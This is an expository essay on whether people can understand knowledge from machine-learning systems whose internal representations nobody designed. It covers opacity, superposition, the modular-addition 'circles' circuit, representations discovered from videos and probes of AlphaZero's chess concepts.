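# Can people understand knowledge produced by machines that form their own representations?

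## What it means to understand a machine's result

In machine learning, a program improves at a task by adjusting itself to examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Such programs now predict the shapes of proteins, read medical scans, play board games better than any person and prove mathematical theorems. As they learn, they build internal descriptions of their material that nobody designed. People can often use the results, and can sometimes confirm that they are right, without knowing why they are right. Philosophers, mathematicians and computer scientists ask whether people can also understand the results, though they do not always mean the same thing by "understand".

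Chess shows the differences on a small scale. King (2026) recounts in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ in a 1997 match. Programmers have since built tables that give the outcome of every position with seven or fewer pieces, computed by working backwards from checkmate. Some of the wins in these tables take hundreds of moves. The moves are correct, but a strong player who goes through one of these wins will meet long stretches in which the pieces seem to wander, and cannot say what a given move is for or why the natural alternative only draws.

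*Performance* is how often a system's outputs are right or useful, whether or not anyone knows why. A chess program performs well if it wins. *Verification* means establishing that a result is correct, as the table does for the puzzling move. It need not show why the result is correct. *Understanding* is grasping why a result holds well enough to explain it, apply it to new cases and see where it would fail. A player who understood the move could find the equivalent move if all the pieces were shifted one file to the left, and would know when the shift made it fail. *Transmission* is passing knowledge from one person to another without the machine that produced it, as when a trainer teaches an ending with the computer switched off.

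A model can perform well and still have a dangerous flaw that people could find by understanding what it learned. *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable*, an article in Nautilus, describes a model that learned from hospital records that asthma lowers the risk for patients with pneumonia. The records did contain this pattern, because the hospital sent pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care, where they almost never developed severe complications. A doctor who gave these patients less care because of the pattern would have put them in danger.

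Researchers could spot the error because this model consisted of written rules. Rich Caruana and colleagues reasoned that a neural network must have learned the same pattern, but nobody could have read it there. The two models differ in *legibility*, or how easily a suitably trained person can follow a representation or an output. Legibility helps people understand a result, but it isn't enough, since people can read every move in the chess tables without understanding why it works.

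### What a neural network is

A neural network is a long calculation that repeats one simple unit. The unit takes in a list of numbers, x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by a weight (a stored number), adds up the products together with one more stored number, b, and passes on the sum. Usually it makes a small adjustment first, such as replacing a negative sum with zero:

a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

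The units are arranged in layers. The first layer receives the raw data, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph. Each later layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs, and the last layer gives the answer.

Training sets the weights, which start out random. The network processes an example, and the training program compares its answer with the desired one. The program then works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would have brought the answer closer, and shifts the weight a little that way. After many rounds, the answers are mostly good. People choose the examples, the arrangement of the layers and the measure of error, but they don't choose the weights.

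An *activation* is the number, or list of numbers, that part of a network produces for a given input (the *a* in the formula). A *representation*, in the usual machine learning sense, is the pattern of internal numbers by which a system encodes something about its input. Some philosophers reserve the word for things that stand for a part of the world. To avoid confusion, *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) mostly uses "learned transformation" for the looser machine learning sense.

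In 1991 Dean Pomerleau trained a network to steer a Humvee from camera images by having it copy his own driving. It seemed to work, according to Scientific American, until the Humvee approached a bridge and suddenly swerved, and Pomerleau had to grab the wheel. He could inspect every weight in the network, but he couldn't tell from the weights what they encoded. By trying the network on many different images, he eventually found that it had been steering by the grass at the roadside, which the bridge didn't have. The network relied on some pattern of activations that went with grass, where a human driver would rely on the concept "edge of the road."

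### Opacity

Pomerleau could not see how his network reached its answers, even though the network was not secret. The philosopher Paul Humphreys (2008) defined this condition, with computer simulations in mind, in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if and only if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", which are roughly the steps that bear on whether the result is justified. Opacity in this sense is relative to a person, since one mathematician may need to see a step in a proof that another skips as trivial. Humphreys called a process *essentially* opaque to a person if that person's nature makes it impossible to know all the relevant elements. He held that most simulations are essentially opaque to people because they run too fast and are too complex for any person or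 group to reproduce or follow.

The definition fits today's language models. According to a June post on the blog Crooked Timber (2026), neither their users nor their engineers can inspect the steps to an output as it appears, and it is far from obvious that they always could afterwards. But much of what happens in a person's own brain is just as inaccessible to that person, according to a March post on the same blog (2026). Opacity by itself is therefore ordinary, and people have long relied on processes they cannot inspect.

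This condition is also hard to pin down. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, complained that Humphreys never settled what a relevant element is. A scientist may well know all the steps of a simulation if it is described as a handful of large ones. Nobody knows them all if it is described as a vast number of single additions, but then it is doubtful that each addition is relevant.

Beisbart's other, more fundamental objection is that someone can verify a result completely without understanding it. He imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows every computation in a simulation and has checked each one. She knows that a certain variable rose above 1 at one step, and that at the step before, it stood above 0.8 and two other variables stood above 0.1. She may still fail to grasp that the later value is high *because* of the earlier ones, and she may be unable to say what would have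 happened if one step had gone wrong.

Beisbart uses a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills to describe what Susan lacks. Someone who understands why a result holds can follow another person's explanation of it and restate that explanation in their own words. They can infer the result from the explanation and the explanation from the result. They can also make both inferences for a similar case, which is what people can't do with simulations. HadCM3, a climate model from the British Met Office, predicted that the global sea level would rise by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. A scientist can know, in a limited sense, why the model gave this figure. It started from certain conditions and used certain equations, and tests indicate that the program solves them properly. But the same scientist could say little about what the figure would be under a different treatment of clouds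 without running the model again.

### When the terms themselves are unfamiliar

A climate model is long, but it represents air, cloud and seawater, and a specialist who opens it in the middle finds quantities with names and units. In *Big Data, Thick Mediation, and Representational Opacity*, Alvarado and Humphreys (2017) described representations that people cannot read in this way. By their definition, which Beisbart quotes, a representation is opaque if either the states of a system or the rules that lead from one state to the next are not presented in a form that people can scrutinise, analyse, interpret and understand. Such representations may have features that "do not correspond to familiar linguistic concepts", and Alvarado and Humphreys ask whether some of these features are "permanently unknowable". A *concept* is a distinction that a person or a system uses to sort cases and draw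 inferences. *Representational opacity* arises when a system's internal categories match no concept that people have.

*Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti 2026) contrasts two ways of using machine learning on brain scans in psychiatry. In the first, a psychiatrist chooses quantities the field already knows, such as cortical thickness, and the model predicts from those. In the second, a network receives the raw image and computes its own intermediate quantities by passing a small grid of weights across the image and summing the weighted values at each position. These quantities may have no clear meaning for a psychiatrist.

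Suppose the hand-made model and the network each reach a diagnosis in a few short steps. One step in the hand-made model raises the risk score because the cortex is 2.1 millimetres thick at a point where 2.6 is usual for the patient's age. One step in the network multiplies the value of quantity 212, which is 0.7, by its weight of 1.3 and adds the result, 0.91, to the risk score. The arithmetic is easy to check, but nobody can say what quantity 212 measures.

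Strangeness is therefore a harder obstacle than length. People can divide a calculation of a billion steps among themselves, sample it and compare parts of it with simpler cases, provided that each part means something on its own. Dividing up the network's calculation only produces shorter calculations about quantities whose meaning people don't know, such as quantity 212. A *feature*, meaning a property of the input that a network encodes, is also often spread over many units, and each unit helps encode many features, so a feature may not correspond to any single numbered quantity.

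Familiar terms do not guarantee understanding either. Beisbart's counterexample is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of squares in which each square switches on or off according to how many of its neighbours are on. A child can learn the rules, but it is very hard to understand how a particular pattern comes about. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg making a similar point. If a computer followed every molecule in a glass of water, it would produce a mountain of tape, and someone would still have to recognise turbulence or temperature in it. Physicists already have those two concepts, but Humphreys noted that some simulations produce large-scale patterns for which someone must first devise a description.

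Ratti thinks Humphreys's conclusion is too bleak. When a network sorts tumours into molecular types, scientists can compare its classes with clinical and laboratory measurements, even if they cannot interpret its internal quantities. People also choose its data and its standard of success. This is a fair reply about performance and verification but, as Ratti grants, it is less helpful to a biologist who wants to know the mechanism of the cancer. Philosophers still dispute how far opacity blocks explanation.

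### Michie's three levels

In 1988 Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, proposed to grade learning programs partly by what people get out of them. King restates the scheme:

- A *weak* learner gets better at prediction by learning from data.
- A *strong* learner also states what it has learned in explicit symbols, such as rules or formulas.
- An *ultra-strong* learner also teaches what it has learned to people, who then do the task better than they could by studying the data alone.

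Most neural networks are weak learners in this sense, however well they perform. The pneumonia model, with its written rules, was a strong one.

Michie's third level doubles as a test of understanding. Lun Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, write it as a subtraction. Researchers draw two groups at random from the same population. One group briefly studies examples of the task, and the other studies the machine's explanation. Both then put the material away and answer new cases. The effect of the explanation is

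E = τ_ex − τ_h

where τ_ex is the average score of the group that had the explanation and τ_h that of the group that studied alone. If the averages were 80 and 65 per cent, the effect would be 15 points. The machine can count as ultra-strong only if the difference is positive and statistical tests rule out luck.

Researchers can run this test without looking inside a learner's head or relying on a designer's claim that a system is "interpretable". As King puts it, the criterion makes explanation an empirical question. Machine explanations can fail this test. Ai and colleagues found that explanations written by language models gave people no advantage over studying alone. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, 2020) reported an earlier experiment in which some machine explanations left people worse off.

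A person can score higher without understanding. Stuart, in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, distinguishes explanatory understanding (grasping a correct explanation) and objectual understanding (grasping how the parts of a subject fit together) from pragmatic understanding, which is closer to skill. His example is "expert vision", such as the ability to see a tumour in an x-ray. These experts have learned something difficult and can use it at will, which Stuart counts as understanding even when they do not grasp the nuances of their own method. A trainee whom a machine had brought to the same level would pass Michie's test, but might be unable to justify a diagnosis and so lack one of the abilities on Hills's list.

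The test has another gap: its new cases come from the same domain as the examples, so students can do well by learning a pattern that holds there, whatever the reason. Students who learned from the pneumonia model that asthma lowers risk would score well on further records from the same hospital without knowing that the rule fails once asthma patients stop getting intensive care.

A lesson can also teach people a result without accurately describing how the machine reached it. King warns that language models can produce persuasive explanations that do not reflect the actual basis of their conclusions, and Crooked Timber remarked that such a model has no access to its own inner workings. If the lesson is correct about the world, people who learn it may well understand the result, but they will not have learned how the machine arrived at it.

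### Not yet explained, or beyond explaining

People who worry about opaque machines may mean that nobody has yet explained a result, or that no human could understand any explanation of it. Pomerleau's swerving Humvee raised only the first, milder worry, and patient testing eventually explained the swerving.

Humphreys's essential opacity concerns the steps of a process, not whether its result can be explained. Nobody can know every step of a very long computation, but there may be a shorter way to reach the same result. Humphreys allowed that the opacity would disappear if mathematicians found exact solutions to a simulation's equations. A result would be impossible to explain only if every adequate account of it used concepts that people cannot acquire. Humphreys touched on that possibility in a footnote, where he counted how far humans could understand "alien categories" among the challenges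 that computational science poses.

It is hard to say what would put a concept out of people's reach. Richardson (2026), writing about the imagined languages of gods and extraterrestrials, argues that human languages can represent any entity that any language can represent. If so, people could coin a word for whatever quantity 212 tracks. But Richardson allows that a language may be alien in the cognitive resources needed to understand it. People might then have the word but be unable to use it, for example to predict a new case or notice a mistake.

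A single good explanation of a result resolves both worries, but a long run of failures leaves both open, because attempts would be likely to fail whether the explanation were merely hard to find or impossible for any human to follow. Beisbart objects to defining opacity as an impossibility, since nobody could then ever overcome it. He treats it as a matter of how difficult it is for people to know and understand why an outcome arises, so it comes in degrees.

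## How a network trained on human data forms its own representations

People supply the examples that a network learns from, and often the right answers too. But training compares the desired answer only with the network's final answer, not with the numbers it computes in between. If two settings of the weights give the same answer to every input, they have the same error, so the error can't be used to choose between them.

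Such a pair is easy to build. Given a picture of a rectangle, one layer of a network might produce two activations, the height (3) and the width (1). The next unit multiplies them by the weights 2 and 5 and gets 2 × 3 + 5 × 1 = 11. If the first layer instead produces the sum and difference of height and width, which are 4 and 2, and the next unit has the weights 3.5 and −1.5, that unit gets 3.5 × 4 − 1.5 × 2 = 11. Its output will also match the original unit's for every other rectangle.

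In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) made the same argument for whole layers. Applying a linear transformation to a layer's activations and its inverse to the weights that follow changes the layer's internal axes but not the model's behavior. This is exact only where the layer passes its sums on unchanged. Where the layer replaces negative sums with zero, it treats the directions of individual units differently from other directions, which encourages features to line up with those units but does not force them to.

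Networks with the same outputs can differ far more than this. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so one picture shows the network's output for every possible input, and researchers can also draw what each inner unit computes. One network came from Picbreeder, an online experiment in which visitors bred images over many generations by picking ones they liked. The other learned to reproduce the finished skull through ordinary training. The bred network came close to having one component for each aspect of the image. In the trained network, related information was spread across several components, which also affected unrelated parts of the picture. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models are disordered in the same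 way, though a network that draws one image is weak evidence for that.

According to *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026), perfect training on infinite data would give a next-word prediction model the same activations in its second-to-last layer every time, up to an unknown linear transformation. Such a transformation could still replace height and width with their sum and difference. Real training is also imperfect, and *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) constructs two models with nearly the same output probabilities but highly dissimilar representations. Even so, separately trained networks often form similar representations.

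### Why the data cannot single out human factors

Photographs of faces vary in lighting, pose and age. A network that kept a separate activation for each of these would be using human concepts, and researchers call such a representation disentangled. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that no method is guaranteed to find a disentangled representation from observations alone, without assumptions about both the model and the data.

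Two factors are enough to see why. Imagine a program that draws grey discs. For each disc it picks two independent numbers from the standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The first number, z₁, sets the disc's size, and the second, z₂, sets its brightness. Now define

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

Sums and differences of independent Gaussians are Gaussian, so u₁ and u₂ each follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance, which measures whether they tend to rise and fall together, is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. For Gaussians built this way, zero covariance implies independence, so (u₁, u₂) has the same distribution as (z₁, z₂). Plotted on a plane, the points (z₁, z₂) form a round cloud that looks the same whether the axes run along the page's edges or its diagonals.

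A second program could pick u₁ and u₂ at random, compute z₁ = (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and z₂ = (u₁ − u₂)/√2, and draw the disc from z₁ and z₂. A disc with z₁ = 1.2 and z₂ = 0.4 would come from u₁ ≈ 1.13 and u₂ ≈ 0.57. Both programs produce the same discs equally often, so nobody could tell which program drew them, however many discs they saw. In the second program, raising u₁ alone makes a disc both larger and brighter. People find size and brightness more natural than u₁ and u₂, for reasons that don't come from the discs.

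The theorem holds for any two or more independent factors, even if their distribution lacks the Gaussian's rotational symmetry, as the uniform distribution does. There are always infinitely many ways to recode the factors so that the new ones have the same distribution as the old ones, but changing any one old factor changes all the new ones.

Disentangling can still work in practice if a method has an *inductive bias*, a built-in preference for some solutions over others, that happens to suit the data. Locatello and colleagues tested how well the biases of existing methods work by training more than 12,000 models, with six methods, seven sets of images and 50 random starts for each setting. The random start and the tuning affected the results more than the choice of method did. Some models separated the factors well, but the researchers found no reliable way to identify those models without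 labels for the true factors.

Human data often include labels, or words that partly serve as labels. A language model has to predict when "Tuesday" will come next and when "Wednesday" will, so its activations must differ between the two cases. Training on text therefore pushes a model to encode distinctions that people make in writing, but it doesn't determine how the model encodes them.

### Directions and superposition

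Researchers who look for features in a trained network usually start from the *linear representation hypothesis*, which holds that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. If a layer has two units, its activation is a point on a plane, and a feature is an arrow from the origin. When several features are present, the activation is the sum of their arrows, each stretched by the strength of its feature:

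h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

Here h is the activation, W₁ is the direction of the first feature, and x₁ is that feature's strength. A later unit can read a feature by multiplying each entry of the activation by the matching entry of the feature's direction and adding the products, which is the kind of sum units already compute.

Elhage and colleagues chose not to define features as properties that people understand. They noted that if AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, found an important chemical structure, people might well not understand it at first.

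A plane has room for only two perpendicular arrows, but a network can store more than two features in it if the arrows don't have to be perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues called this *superposition*. They trained small networks to compress five features into two units and then reconstruct them. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

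A calculation by hand shows how the pentagon lets two numbers pick out one feature among five. Let the features A, B, C, D and E point at 0, 72, 144, 216 and 288 degrees. If only A is present, with strength 1, the activation is (1, 0). The reading for each feature is the cosine of the angle between its arrow and A's: 1 for A, 0.31 for B and E, and −0.81 for C and D. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and replacing negative results with zero leaves A at 0.69 and the other four at zero.

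The scheme fails when A and C are present together. Their arrows add up to (0.19, 0.59), and the readings are 0.19 for A, 0.62 for B, 0.19 for C and −0.50 for D and E. After the same subtraction, only B remains, even though it was absent. Superposition therefore works well only if features rarely occur together.

It also explains why a single unit so often has no clear meaning. In the pentagon, all five features change the first unit's activation, so a person who recorded only that unit would see it respond to an apparently random mixture of things, even if each feature was familiar. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to address this problem by separating the overlapping features.

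Larger layers have room for far more features because, although a space of n dimensions holds only n perpendicular directions, the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) gives a proof that a layer can hold a number of features exponential in its number of neurons, in a form that later units can still read by simple sums. But *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes a regime in a simple model where some features overlap and the network drops others entirely. Even people who could read the network's activations perfectly could not recover the dropped features from them.

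### Features that need more than one direction

Some features cannot be represented by a single direction in a network's activation space. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. A straight line from Monday to Sunday would put those two days at opposite ends, even though they are consecutive.

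A language model may use several dimensions to represent a simple count. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, can tell where to break lines in fixed-width text, although it receives the text as a list of code numbers rather than an image of the page. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found that it keeps a running count of the characters since the last line break. When the researchers averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages traced a twisting curve that needed about six dimensions. A straight-line fit still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect, so a good fit of this kind doesn't prove that the model represents the count along a single direction. The bends make different counts easier to tell apart than they would be on a straight line. Replacing the position on the curve with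 that of a different count changed where the model broke the line, which shows that the model uses the curve.

The circular shape can also mislead, because the circle seems to be seven separate states that happen to lie in a ring. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether the points between Monday and Tuesday on the circle represent anything. They moved the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, around the circle in equal steps. The model's output hardly changed near each day and changed abruptly in between. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early" and "very late" shift a day towards its neighbours, as would happen if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta and colleagues found the shift too, but it was small. Clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days lie 44 to 60 degrees apart. The phrase "very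 rainy", which doesn't refer to time, had an effect of similar size.

Researchers have therefore kept a weaker version of the hypothesis. In *How to track your tangent space*, Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) describe a version in which an activation is a sum of single directions and a few multi-dimensional pieces, such as circles. In three language models, they found that the single directions carried most of the content that people could interpret. This result depends on their J-lens, a tool that converts activations into likely words. They also showed that it is possible to change the J-lens's readings without changing the model's outputs.

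In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) studied a method that controls a model's behaviour by adding one fixed direction to its activations. Across 36 sets of questions about behaviour and personality, the method worked more reliably where examples with and without the target behaviour were well separated along that direction. Some behaviours apparently have no single direction that captures them well.

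### A network that adds on circles

Researchers have traced the representation in one small network from input to answer. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the type of network behind language models, to add numbers modulo 113. Modular addition wraps around like a clock, where three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. Here the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 50 + 80 gives 130 − 113 = 17.

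The network received each number as a list of 113 entries, all zero except a single 1. Nothing in this encoding indicates that 50 comes after 49, or that the symbols are numbers. The training set contained 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, with their answers.

The trained network places the numbers around circles. For a frequency k, it encodes the number a by

cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113

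These are the coordinates of a point on a circle that moves k/113 of a full turn each time a increases by 1. This network relied on five such circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On the circle with k = 14, 50 is at 70.1 degrees and 80 is at 328.1 degrees. The angles add up to 398.2 degrees, which is a full turn plus 38.2 degrees. That is the angle for 17, so adding the angles gives the remainder of 50 + 80 without subtracting 113.

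Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network adds the angles by means of two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

It then scores every possible answer c from 0 to 112 by how closely c's position matches the combined angle:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

The final score of c is the sum of this quantity over the five frequencies, and the answer with the highest score wins. For 50 + 80, the candidate 17 gives a + b − c = 113. At every frequency that is a whole number of turns, so each cosine is exactly 1. The table shows the scores of 17 and two rivals if all the frequencies count equally. (In the real network, each has its own weight.)

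| Frequency k | c = 17 | c = 18 | c = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.000 | 0.712 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1.000 | −0.367 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1.000 | −0.651 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1.000 | −0.692 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1.000 | −0.969 | −0.418 |
| Sum | 5.000 | −1.967 | 1.395 |

A single circle would rank 17 first, but by a small margin. Because 113 is prime, no wrong answer can score 1 on any circle, but some come close. On the circle for frequency 14, the number 25 scores 0.998 because it lies one step away from 17 (8 × 14 = 112). On the circle for frequency 35, the same two numbers are almost opposite each other. With five circles, the near misses largely cancel out.

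### How researchers decoded it

The first clue was a repeating pattern in the weights that encode the input numbers. Nanda and colleagues applied a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern down into waves, to these weights and found that only six frequencies had any appreciable strength. The later parts of the network made significant use of five of them. The activations inside the network rose and fell at the same frequencies.

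They then worked backwards from the answer. The weights that turn the 512 units of the main layer into scores were almost entirely a combination of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The quantities these weights extract from the units matched cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), which accounted for 93 to 98 per cent of the variation. Of the 512 units, 433 closely followed a simple formula in a single frequency.

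A good fit could still be a coincidence, so the researchers tested the formula by altering the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the network's error much larger, while removing everything else from the scores reduced the error by 70 per cent. Replacing the activations of the 433 units with the values from the formula did not change accuracy. When the researchers deleted the ten directions through which the main layer feeds the scores, the network did worse than random guessing.

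The explanation also accounted for a delayed jump in performance during training, which researchers call *grokking*. Early on, the network answered all its training pairs correctly but did badly on new ones. After around 10,000 passes through the data, it rather suddenly began to get the new ones right. Nanda and colleagues used the five frequencies to measure how much of the circle method was in place at each moment. The network memorised the training pairs during the first 1,400 passes, then built the circles between passes 1,400 and 9,400, while its score on new pairs stayed flat. After that, a penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers, and the score jumped.

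The circles were an unfamiliar way to represent whole numbers for addition, but researchers came to understand them fully. This was a favourable case because the network was tiny, the researchers could run it on every possible input, and the mathematics they needed had existed for two centuries. They had to recognise a known concept in an unexpected place, which is easier than acquiring a new one. Nanda and colleagues noted that even this took a great deal of manual effort.

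### Revisions to the explanation

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the method above the Clock and reported that slightly different networks used another method, the Pizza, which also places numbers on circles. A Pizza network takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle instead of adding their angles. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is on. This fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. On a twelve-hour clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 and the midpoint of 2 and 8 are both at the centre, although the sums are 8 and 10. Networks solve this problem by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one are not opposite on the others.

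*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) re-examined trained networks from that study and found that the supposed Clocks and Pizzas had nearly identical geometry. Both add the two points, as a Pizza does. The paper concluded that the pure Clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice. Adding the points multiplies each cosine by an extra factor, |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, which lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how far apart the two numbers are. For 50 + 80 it lowers the score of 17 from 5 to about 3.9. On any one circle the factor is the same for every candidate c, so 17 still has the highest score. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken and colleagues, 2025) described a single method behind all these networks, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which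 recovers a number from its remainders after division by several others.

An explanation can predict a network's answers almost perfectly and still be wrong about an intermediate step. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) listed every candidate explanation for networks small enough to allow it. They found that several different sub-networks reproduced the same behaviour, and that a single sub-network often had several interpretations. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports the same problem in full-sized language models, where rival explanations were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

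A structure that researchers find in a network may also have no part in the calculation they want to explain. Llama-3.1-8B arranges the months in a circle, but Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that it works out "six months after August" by addition rather than by moving around the circle. It adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same 28 units as for ordinary sums, and only then converts 14 into February. They confirmed this by copying activations from the question about months into an unrelated addition problem, which tended to make the model answer 14. For many questions that the model got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", it had computed the right sum, 30, but failed to convert it into a month.

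### Variables found in videos

The designers of the addition task knew what the inputs were. In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) gave a program only videos of moving objects and had it look for the *state variables*, the smallest set of quantities that fully describes what the object is doing. Although one frame of their video contains 49,152 numbers, a simple pendulum needs only two state variables, the angle of the arm and how fast that angle is changing.

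The method first trains a network to predict the next two frames from the last two, passing the information through a layer much smaller than the images. The program then estimates how many independent quantities this layer encodes by counting how many recorded activations lie within a small distance r of a given one. The count grows in proportion to r if the activations fill a line, to r² if they fill a surface, and so on. Finally, a second network compresses the layer to that many numbers, which serve as the state variables.

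A double pendulum, with one arm hanging from the end of another, has four variables: two angles and two speeds. The program estimated 4.7, according to Columbia Engineering (2022), where the researchers worked. Because positions and speeds come in pairs, the method rounds to the nearest even number, which gives the correct answer of four. Two of the program's variables corresponded loosely to the angles of the arms. The researchers compared the other two with speeds, energies and various combinations of known quantities, but nothing matched well. Each time they restarted the program, it found the same number of variables, but the variables themselves were different.

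The two angles and two speeds of a double pendulum already describe its motion completely, so any valid set of four variables must be a recoding of them. Columbia Engineering therefore went too far, at least for this system, in announcing the result as the discovery of "alternative physics". Tests by Chen and colleagues also suggest a recoding. A small extra network, trained on examples with known values, could estimate both angles from the program's four variables to within about 10 degrees on average, and the speeds more roughly. Much of the familiar information was spread across the four variables, as size and brightness are spread across u₁ and u₂. The variables changed from one restart to the next, as one would expect from Locatello and colleagues' work when nothing in the data favours one recoding over another.

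In other videos, the program found eight variables for a lava lamp and 24 for flames in a fireplace, and it could use them to predict the following frames. Physicists have no independent way to confirm those numbers, let alone say what each variable measures.

People can make such variables more orderly by requiring them to change smoothly as the object moves. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) describes a later version of the method that adds this requirement. The variables then followed smooth paths that researchers could analyse further, instead of jumping about in a highly disorganised way. The requirement is an inductive bias supplied by the researchers, since the videos alone did not lead the program to smooth variables.

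## How closely learned representations match human concepts

Chen and colleagues' program found variables for a double pendulum that held much of the information in the angles and speeds physicists use, but arranged it differently. Researchers have two main ways to measure how close such a match is. They can test whether they can read a concept people already have from a network's activations, or they can have people and networks group the same objects and compare the groupings.

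### Reading known concepts from activations

A *probe* is a small formula that researchers fit to a finished network. It estimates the value of a concept from a layer's activations, using the same kind of weighted sum that a unit computes. The network itself stays unchanged. Researchers choose the weights so that the estimates agree with known values on many examples, and then try the probe on new ones. They score it by

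r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c is the true value, ĉ is the probe's estimate and c̄ is the average of the true values. Suppose White is 0, 1, 2 and 3 pawns ahead in four chess positions, and a probe estimates 0.5, 1, 2 and 2.5. The squared errors add up to 0.5 and the squared distances from the average (1.5) add up to 5, so r² is 1 − 0.5/5 = 0.9. A probe that always answered 1.5 would score 0.

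In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) applied probes to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that became better at chess than any person by playing against itself. Its network passes an encoding of the board through 20 layers, each with 16,384 activations. The researchers treated a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. Some of their concepts were simple, such as whether a player still has both bishops. Others came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program whose designers had written formulas for things like king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). The researchers took positions from 100,000 games chosen at random from an archive of human play.

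A probe with 16,384 weights could largely compute a concept itself, and we would then learn little about the network from its success. McGrath and colleagues therefore added a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. They also fitted the same probes to the raw encoding of the board to see what the network's layers had added, and to random numbers to check whether the probes could fit even noise.

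Many concepts were easier to read from the network's layers than from the raw board. One was Stockfish's overall score for a position, which combines all its formulas. The researchers had saved copies of the network throughout its million training steps, so they could also see when each concept appeared. Probes could barely read the overall score at first, and their accuracy began to rise substantially only after 16,000 steps. By 64,000 steps, probes on the tenth layer and beyond reached an r² above 0.75, and accuracy levelled off at 128,000. For many other concepts, accuracy started to rise at around 32,000 steps, about 3 per cent of the way through training. The network's preferences among opening moves changed quickly in the same period. A second training run produced a very similar pattern.

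The match was far from complete. Probes did poorly on some concepts at every layer, especially those about pawns. The penalty on probe weights may partly explain this, because a position usually has more pawns than other pieces and a probe needs more weights to track them. Probes detected threats and material imbalances best in the early layers and less well after that. The network may have used this information and then discarded it, or re-encoded it in a form that a simple sum cannot pick up.

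Among the positions where the probe for the overall score was most wrong, it rated 12 too favourably for White. In all 12, Black's queen could be captured. Stockfish can leave this out of its scoring formula because its search follows an exchange of pieces to the end. AlphaZero's search may stop partway through an exchange, so its network has to anticipate the capture. The two programs seem to use slightly different concepts of a good position, each suited to how the program searches.

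McGrath and colleagues point out that a probe can also succeed because the network encodes something that is only correlated with the concept, as Pomerleau's steering network did with roadside grass. Testing on new positions does not rule this out if the correlation holds there too. The probes show that the network contains information about king safety, but not that it uses this information to choose a move.

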